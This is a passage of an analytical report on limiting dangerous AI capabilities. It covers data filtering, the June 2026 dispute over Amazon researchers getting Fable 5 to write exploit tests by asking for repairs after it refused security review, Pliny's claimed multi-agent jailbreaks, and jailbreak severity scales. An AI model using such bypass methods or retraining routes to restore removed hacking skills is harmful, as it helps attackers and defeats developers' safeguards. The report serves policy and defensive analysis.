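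In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data. Rathi works at Anthropic, which has an interest in filtering working. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

The researchers measured the damage by how much computation an unfiltered model would need in training to predict medical text equally well, which is the compute-equivalent gain in reverse. To match the largest filtered model, it would need one 7,000th as much, compared with about one 30th when they filtered whole documents. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and an AI judge rated its written answers to common health questions at most a tenth as correct as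 the unfiltered model's. It lost a little ability in biology and none that the researchers could detect in other subjects.

Someone with the weights can train the model directly on medical text, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't mean that an attacker has to repeat the training with 7,000 times the computation. Rathi and Radford measured how much of this text each of their largest models needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Compared with a model that had gone through unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as much.

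That is a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering documents. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. They compared filtering with different methods of suppression, and one team measured how well the models predicted text while the other used quiz questions. Medicine is also a far broader subject than biological threats, so a document filter probably misses more of it. The gap is a reason not to treat "ten times more resistant" as a general property of filtering.

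The effect of model size is also uncertain. Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, but those models needed less retraining to recover it, relative to the computation originally used to train them. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses.

### What search can and cannot supply

Most users will never retrain a model, but nearly all can paste in a document or let the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether providing information this way restores what filtering removed. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary.

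The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the summary and trivial with it, so any model that reads competently should pass. The result therefore shows that search can replace a missing fact, but not that a model given many papers could plan an experiment it had never learned to plan, or notice that a published procedure leaves something out. The researchers also point out that if the answer is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model.

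The theorem-proving study gives some idea of what happens when the missing capability is a skill. It compared three models on a set of university-level math problems and a set of olympiad-style ones. Each model had 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | Searched the theorem library | University problems solved (of 186) | Olympiad-style problems solved (of 244) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (general) | Yes | 25 | 35 |
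| Goedel-Prover-V2 (specialised) | No | 40 | 205 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 after 100 search examples | Yes | 48 | 200 |

Qwen3-32B solved only 35 of the olympiad-style problems even though it could look up any theorem in the library, while the specialised model solved 205 without looking anything up. Qwen3-32B had difficulty writing valid Lean proofs, which looking up theorems could not fix.

Search did help the model that already had the skill, raising the number of university problems it solved from 40 to 48. Of those 48 solutions, 36 used at least one theorem that the original model had never produced in any of its attempts. Many of those theorems must have been convenient rather than necessary, because the original model had solved 40 problems without search. Search made no real difference on the olympiad-style problems, where specialised theorems matter less.

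Search is therefore most likely to restore a filtered model's capability when the model has the general skill and lacks only particular facts, as with some biology questions. Building a difficult exploit probably takes more than missing facts, since most models in ExploitBench failed even with the source code and the patch.

Supplying the missing text to a closed model also risks detection. A user who pastes dangerous material into Fable exposes it to Anthropic's classifiers. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model gives a classifier more to detect when it has to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject.

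No developer monitors how people use an open-weight model. Circuit breaking stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

Developers can use the same property to give vetted customers what the public model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect a filtered model to a restricted database, which would supply facts but not skills. To restore skills, Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model further on the removed material and offering the result only to approved users. They found that much of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so the developer would not have to start from scratch.

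### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied data removal to one of the strongest open-weight models. It took hacking material out of the text and the practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also trained a similar version without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

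| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the hacking material included and by 47.7 points with it removed, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The removal looks more effective if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Moonshot designed the test and benefits from the result, which lets it claim to be both responsible and competitive.

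Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so this did not test filtering from the start of training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking was already in the weights before the filtering, and the extra training may have brought it out.

General coding ability could explain the rest. Building an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, running programs, working out why they fail and trying again, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. Small improvements in these skills can add up over a long task. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰), one that gets 98% right finishes 82%, and one that gets 99% right finishes 90%. These completion rates are illustrative, but they are close to Moonshot's three scores for its own models. In this example,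 the cuts would have lowered the model's success rate per step from 99% to 98%.

K3 is evidence that coding ability doesn't automatically bring hacking ability. It was a strong general model, but TechInformed reports that in government tests it scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. The Decoder connects this weakness to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers. If it did, K3 would have learned coding from those answers but little about building exploits, because Fable's filters would have blocked most of that material.

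Better coding alone also doesn't easily explain Moonshot's figures. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, only about five points more than K3, while its hacking score rose by nearly 48 points. The tests may have very different scales, but the jump could also come from hacking skills that K3 already had, or from relevant material that the cuts missed. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in a filter's error rate made it much less effective. Telling these explanations apart would require a model of similar strength that had never been trained on hacking material.

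The 81% is also weak evidence about the hardest exploits. K3.1 Pro was one of the open-weight models that failed Hacktron's PHP test, but it might have failed even without Moonshot's cuts, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher on Moonshot's test and got no further on Hacktron's.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers until it published the weights. Moonshot published them in early November, so others can now also try to train the missing skill back in. They may find suitable training material more easily than in biology, since exploits are easier to check. The model's size is a bigger obstacle, because its weights fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and retraining it would take a cluster of expensive chips.

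Few attackers would have a reason to restore the hacking ability that Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro, because they could download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash instead. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the limits of what open-weight models can do in hacking, and on its own test the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score by a few points, from above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's to below it.

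## What counts as reaching a restricted capability

Whether a user has reached a restricted capability depends partly on what they could already do by other means. In June 2026, a disagreement over this point took Anthropic's two best models offline for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do work that its filters were supposed to block. US officials concluded that a dangerous model was open to misuse, but Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got nothing from it that weaker models didn't offer.

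### The June dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. By that Thursday, Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials that day, on a call scheduled for another subject. The Decoder cites reports that executives of other technology companies raised concerns too. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026), so it had a financial reason to want Fable to stay on sale.

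Officials then argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in several tense calls. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's report that the officials saw Amazon's findings as proof of a national security problem. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The order reached Anthropic on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. US export controls treat giving technology to a noncitizen as an export even inside the country, according to another Fortune (2026) article. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

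David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order the next day. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he alleged that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. Sacks thought this was inconsistent, because Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding it hard to see how "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could be anything but serious.

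Anthropic gave its side on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could identify them without any bypass. It also argued that every safeguard in the industry can be beaten in some narrow way, so recalling models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases.

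On June 30, Anthropic published fuller results, which disclosed something its first statement had left out: in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable. It also tried the exploit task on eight less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran this comparison itself while its best products were off the market, so it had good reason to want this result.

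The main outside support came from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had asked her to read Amazon's paper, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considered this routine defensive work and did not think Fable's safeguards had failed by allowing it.

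Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying an outside expert who had read the paper. But Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The security professionals who signed an open letter with her against the controls had not read the paper.

Her account and Anthropic's may describe the same code. To show that a repair works, a test usually has to trigger the flaw in the old version and fail to trigger it in the new one, so an attacker could use a defender's test as the beginning of an exploit.

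If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's researchers could have got the same help from a weaker public model, such as Opus 4.8, as they got from Fable. But the comparison is little evidence of what else the same method could have produced. Known and planted flaws are easy targets, and a model can't show exceptional skill on a task that weaker models can also do. A better test would have used the method on difficult, unpublished flaws and checked whether Fable did things that weaker models could not. None of the accounts of Amazon's work describes such a test.

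This gap is the best argument for the officials' caution. One of Anthropic's own investors had warned them about a model whose hacking skills Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, and they could not know how far the bypass went. The gap is a weaker argument for their order, which also cut off Mythos 5. That model's approved users already had fewer safeguards, so a hole in Fable's filters made no difference to them. Semafor connects the order to a separate worry that an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos, which would better explain why the order included Mythos 5.

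The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic later let everyone use version 5.1 to search source code for flaws, which allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get.

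### What the safety margin protects

Anthropic could call the bypass minor because Fable's filters block many requests that Anthropic doesn't consider dangerous. In July, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort hacking requests.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
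| High-risk dual use | Building exploits; breaking into a network to test it; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; repairing known flaws | Allow, with some false alarms |

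A hypothetical filter might rate requests from 0 to 100, with anything above 80 clearly harmful, and a user might have a disguise that lowers every rating by 20 points. If the filter blocks only ratings above 80, a request for a complete exploit that should rate 90 gets a 70 and passes. If the filter has a margin and blocks everything above 50, it still stops that request. The disguise does let through a search for ordinary flaws that should rate 65, but that request was probably harmless anyway. This would be a minor jailbreak, and on June 30 Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

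Real disguises may lower some ratings more than others. One might make a single kind of harmful request look innocent but fail to hide the rest. Anthropic rates most of these narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only one thing with them. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could use it at every stage of an attack instead of finding a new jailbreak for each.

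Amazon's finding doesn't fit the minor class perfectly. Finding known flaws is in the low-risk row, but building exploits is in the high-risk row even if other models can do it. Judged by the type of task, the researchers had once got past a block that Anthropic considered important. Anthropic instead looked at what the researchers had gained, and by that test they had not. Sacks applied neither test and treated any bypass as access to the weapon.

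The line between the two middle rows is also hard for a filter to apply, because it depends on the answer. When a user asks Fable to examine a file, nobody knows yet whether it will find a trivial mistake or a flaw that no other model would have found. A classifier can read the answer as Fable writes it, but it can't run the other models to check whether they would have found the same thing. Anthropic therefore has to guess from the request, and it needs a wide margin because those guesses can be wrong.

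The margin also makes simple counts of jailbreaks hard to interpret. 0DIN, which sells jailbreak scanning, was testing its collection of known jailbreaks on Fable 5 when the model was suspended. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The testing was incomplete, so 11 is a minimum. The drop is encouraging, but the count doesn't separate jailbreaks that reached something dangerous from those that got only into the margin, and a wider margin leaves room for more harmless jailbreaks.

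In biology, Anthropic later narrowed the margin so that far fewer harmless requests set off the classifier. This helps users but leaves less room for error. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 50 to 75 would let through many ordinary requests, but also the exploit with its 20-point disguise. A developer can safely narrow the margin only if its classifier has become harder to evade.

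### Pliny's claims

Another claim about Fable 5 circulated at the same time as Amazon's, and people sometimes confused the two. Hall, for example, attributes the shutdown to a viral jailbreak, although Anthropic and Fortune both trace it to Amazon's report. The viral claim came from a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, who announced on X shortly after the launch that they had "liberated" the model.

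According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported using several AI agents together to get useful answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots, along with the supposed system prompt for Fable, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Revealing the prompt doesn't count as reaching a restricted capability, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't consider their disclosure a security problem.

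Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with almost any language model. The classifiers run separately, so a user who talks the model out of a refusal still has to get past them. Anthropic also examined the examples and concluded that Fable had not produced some of them and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Some could plausibly have come from another model, because Fable hands blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and a screenshot may show that model's answer. SecurityWeek doesn't report whether this happened here.

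Outsiders had little evidence for judging the jailbreak. Anthropic had the usage records but also an interest in finding no jailbreak, and Pliny, who had a reputation to keep up, had screenshots. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Fable's restriction on creating cyberattacks had failed within days, but didn't discuss what anyone had gained from the failure. Someone could have tested this fairly inexpensively by sending the same requests to Opus 4.8 and having experts compare the two sets of answers without knowing which model had written each. If the experts saw no difference, Pliny had got past a refusal without reaching anything that Anthropic was holding back.

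Pliny claimed success again in July, after Fable returned with its stricter filter. Independent evidence gives this claim little support but doesn't refute it. FAR.AI's tests that month, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but they could have missed a narrow one. On August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still mentioned only one jailbreak of Fable 5, the alleged narrow one behind the June order.

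### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the June confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Security teams have long rated software flaws with a shared system called CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* examines which lessons from it could apply to jailbreak ratings. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

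The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. Both cover only hacking and give each jailbreak four scores.

| Score | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's version 1.0, November (each score 0–3) |
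|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0: no better than what other models or tools already offer. 3: about as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Breadth | How many different tasks or targets it works on. 0 if it works on a single flaw | 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
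| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with AI | 0: a knowledgeable person has to steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Full score if it is public | 0: needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

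The first two scores measure how much harm a jailbreak could do, and the last two measure how soon someone might do it. Adding them up would give some jailbreaks a high total even though they offer attackers nothing new. For example, if a model's answers are no better than a search engine's, a jailbreak that works on it for every kind of attack, that a novice can use and that anyone can look up would still get 0 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 9 points out of 12, on the Forum's scale.

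Both frameworks avoid this by making the other scores depend on capability gain. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 and isn't scored further. The Forum uses the capability gain score to set both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak matters only if it produces a better attack than those already for sale.

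If officials had used either scale in June, the argument would have been about a single score, the one for capability gain. Sacks and Anthropic could have agreed that Amazon's method was easy to discover, took some manual work and applied to a limited range of tasks. Based on Anthropic's tests, the method would have scored zero for capability gain and so received the lowest rating overall. Sacks thought the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, so he would have scored the gain close to the maximum. A shared scale would not have settled this disagreement, but both sides would have known which test to run.

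Anthropic treats the calculated level as a minimum. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if a jailbreak uncovers a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. This stops a developer from lowering a high score afterwards. A developer that wanted a low rating would instead have to judge the capability gain to be zero at the start, and the rule does less to prevent that.

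The Forum's version is still provisional. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the group will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. The Forum advises against relying on it before then. It also warns that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless. Developers should still deal with such cases through their ordinary policies and security processes.

### The same answer on two dates

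Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that many other programs rely on. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that same month, and assumes that no other tool or model could do so at the time. The jailbreak would rate as severe because it would give its user access to many systems before their owners knew about the flaw.

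If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets exactly the same answer, the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and any attacker can read about it. The rating differs only because the alternatives available to the attacker have changed.

That seems right for Log4Shell. An attacker looking for servers that still have the flaw would use a free scanner, and a modern model may reproduce details of the flaw from its training data. If a scale rated both answers the same, a developer's security staff would spend time on jailbreaks that make no difference. The scale would also make a model look more dangerous the more information it could provide about old, public flaws, even though defenders need that information.

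Amazon's finding resembles the present-day case, at least for the flaws that were already public. No scanner or website could have listed the planted flaws, so Anthropic's comparison with other models matters more for those. That comparison is the only evidence that an attacker could have found them some other way.

### When the alternatives get worse

In practice, the baseline in these frameworks only rises, because new tools appear, open-weight models improve, and attackers keep whatever they have downloaded. A jailbreak rated critical today may be rated zero in two years, even though its output is just as dangerous. The lower rating is not a concern if the alternatives are harmless scanners and public advice, but if the alternative is a new unguarded model that will build exploits for anyone, the rating has fallen because the world has become more dangerous.

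The problem is worst when several models share a weakness. If users can jailbreak five public models into giving the same dangerous help, fixing one changes little for an attacker who can turn to the other four, so each developer can truthfully report that its own jailbreak adds nothing. Each rating correctly measures the effect of one fix alone, but the ratings don't show that fixing all five models would remove the help. If four developers fixed their models, the rating for the fifth model's jailbreak would rise from zero to high without any change to that model. FAR.AI's July results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that such shared weaknesses are a real concern.

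An older scoring system treats this case in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* doesn't compare a jailbreak's output with other tools. It gives more points to techniques that work on more companies' models:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q)

Here V is the share of companies whose models the technique beats, M the share of models it beats, S the share of subjects it works on and Q the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique beats models from three of five companies and seven of ten models overall, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality, so it scores 6.95. If it beat models from all five companies, the increase in V alone would raise the score to 7.95. A jailbreak therefore gets a higher severity score when it works on every company's models. But a reviewer who counted the other jailbroken models as existing tools would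 credit it with no capability gain.

0DIN's score has the opposite fault, because it would rate a widespread trick highly even if the trick produced only common knowledge. It would be better to report both numbers. A developer needs the capability gain to decide whether its own fix is urgent, and a government needs to know how many models share the weakness to decide whether to press for a common fix. When measuring the gain, reviewers could also leave out of the comparison any model that produces the output only when jailbroken. Five companies with the same weakness then couldn't use each other's models to excuse their own, though the measure would overstate the gain for attackers who already know how to jailbreak a rival model.

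### Who chooses the comparison

Small choices about which tools count as existing can change the result. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's June comparison were its own. Including them was reasonable, since anyone could use them, but it means that each new general model a company releases makes later jailbreaks of its restricted models look less serious. It also matters whether the comparison models have their safeguards on. Anthropic said that other public models could find Amazon's flaws without a bypass, but it did not say under what conditions they wrote the exploit demonstration.

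Hints also matter. The FreeBSD tests showed that a model that recognises a flaw in a chosen function may miss it when given the whole file. A company that wants a low rating could wait until the jailbroken model has found the flaw, point other models to the right place, and report that they found it too. A fair comparison gives the other models only what the jailbroken model had at the start.

Before concluding that other models can do the same task, reviewers also need to agree on how many tries those models get and how much the tries can cost. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in 90% of runs and a general model finds it in 5%. After 45 runs, the general model has the same 90% chance of having found it at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). If each run costs a dollar and a program can check the results, the jailbreak saves an attacker perhaps $44, which hardly matters. If each run costs $200,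 or someone has to check every answer by hand, the gain is considerable.

Biology would be harder still, because reviewers can't test the answers as they can test exploits. Experts would have to compare the answers by reading them, and an answer that leaves out one essential detail may look almost as good as one that includes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want severity standards for other catastrophic risks as well as hacking, which would require a way around this problem.

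They support Anthropic's scale but object to companies rating jailbreaks of their own products. A developer that boasts that its model resists outside testers has a reason to rate their findings as less severe, and the rating criteria were mostly secret until recently. Anthropic now runs a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking, and it requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons is much more closed, and forbids participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent.

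Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be able to appeal a rating to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to receive and grade the reports, as one in computer security has done for software flaws since 1988. For capability gain, that organisation would need to keep its own set of comparison models and fix the hints and budget in advance. A company under pressure, as Anthropic was in June, would then not choose the models its own is compared with.

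## What access controls achieve over time

As other models improve, attackers can get more of what a restricted model offers elsewhere. The companies that restrict their models accept this but argue that the delay is useful. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Project Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes much the same argument for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme. The delay helps only if defenders fix more flaws during it than they otherwise would, and if it lasts long enough for the fixes to reach users.

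### Who gets in and what they get

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself, but the newer programmes take applications. The table lists their main terms, which come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and a help page that OpenAI updated in November.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Some of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; multi-factor login for organisations |
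| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Building exploits, authorised break-in tests | Evidence of past testing work; background checks; company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | The security rules for Red Team Access and more; a joint review with the US government |
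| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Identity check; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Building exploits, break-in tests, specialised hacking models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos, but the hacking safeguards vary by tier. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are not allowed for anyone. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to use Claude for its clients, who may receive the finished work but may not prompt the model.

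Anthropic considers direct access to Mythos the riskiest kind, because a malicious user could steer the model towards something harmful. It is therefore also building Mythos into its partners' security tools, whose users receive a patch or an alert but cannot ask for an exploit.

Much of the vetting protects the account rather than testing the applicant's motives. Someone who stole an approved account could use the restricted model without a jailbreak. From December 15, Anthropic will bar even Defense Access customers from connecting their software with long-lived keys, which a thief could copy and keep using.

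Members also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their data and has people review what its automated checks flag, although some organisations are exempt. Daybreak members aren't automatically exempt from data retention either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its hacking model, to selected Red customers on November 5 and added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

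### Whether defenders use the time well

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on the head start. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, counted the flaws that 13 Glasswing firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published each month from October 2025 to September 2026. The comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei and Lenovo, which Anthropic bars from all its models.

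The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the firms without access from the change at the firms with it. Anything that raised both groups' numbers in the same proportion cancels out. Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

where N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month. The firm term removes lasting differences between firms, the month term removes changes common to all of them, and β measures what is left for access to explain. The estimate of β was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the firms with access published about 119% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The ranges in the table follow from the study's standard errors.

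| Comparison | Period | Change in flaws published | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% | −21% to +18% |

These ranges may be too narrow because only 13 firms had access. In a test designed for such small groups, the main result was still very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The pretend launch had no effect, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging.

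The result was weaker against non-Chinese firms, which could use the public Claude and GPT models, so part of the 119% may reflect the value of having any leading American model. Mosk allowed for this by adding a separate change in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and still found an effect of Mythos. The shorter period may also explain some of the gap, since the comparison had to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. Even against the Chinese firms, the effect was smaller in the first two months than later.

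Staff at the average Glasswing firm went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, which is the most direct sign that Mythos helped. But these finds account for only about a third of the rise in published flaws, or two fifths if some flaws with no named finder count as internal. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled, and most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using public models.

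The number of high-impact flaws rose even more than the total. Repairs also seem to have kept up, at least for flaws that became public. Among flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a large reporting programme, passed to software makers, the study rules out a slowdown in repairs of more than about 13%. But Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most are still unpublished. The study implies only about 470 extra publications a month across the 13 firms. The two figures may not cover the same organisations, but the gap suggests a large backlog of repairs that public records don't show.

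There is no clear evidence that attacks fell. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication dropped by about two thirds, from 1.4%. However, the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 for each month's publications. That was 1.7% of the roughly 377 flaws the 13 firms had been publishing each month (13 × 29). If they publish 470 more a month that nobody attacks, the share falls to 0.8% without any change in what attackers do.

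The numbers rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already found most of the flaws they used in those months, so any benefit could also come later. A published fix protects only the people who install it, and the study doesn't measure how many do.

Some of the benefit may have spread beyond Glasswing's members. After the launch, outside researchers who had specialised in members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Part of the decline in members' code may continue an earlier trend.

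Mosk compared firms that had access to Mythos with firms that did not. The study is good evidence that access helped the chosen firms find more flaws, but it does not show whether a restricted release was better than an open one. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have had it, but so would thousands of other defenders.

### How long the head start lasts

On May 22, 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. If a model with a filter counts as widely available, this happened 18 days later, when Fable 5 was released to the public with the same weights as Mythos 5. But an attacker needs a model that will build the exploit, and that is most likely to be an open-weight model.

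Estimates vary on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability, up from three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a longer lag on those with private questions. Developers can't train on private questions, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth. Mosk also cites the UK AI Security Institute, which compared two Chinese open-weight models with American ones on hacking tasks. The last column of the table adds each lag to April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

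| Estimate | Lag | When an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | August to October 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

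The earliest of these dates were too early for building exploits. In US government tests that Mosk cites, GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Kimi K3 later scored 32 but did not complete an exploit.

An average lag is a poor guide to when open-weight models will match a model that was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models trail that trend by four months, they would match Mythos Preview after about eleven months, around March 2027. Epoch AI's plausible range of 3 to 13 months ahead would put the date between November 2026 and September 2027. This rough calculation fits the forecast better than the four-month lag alone does.

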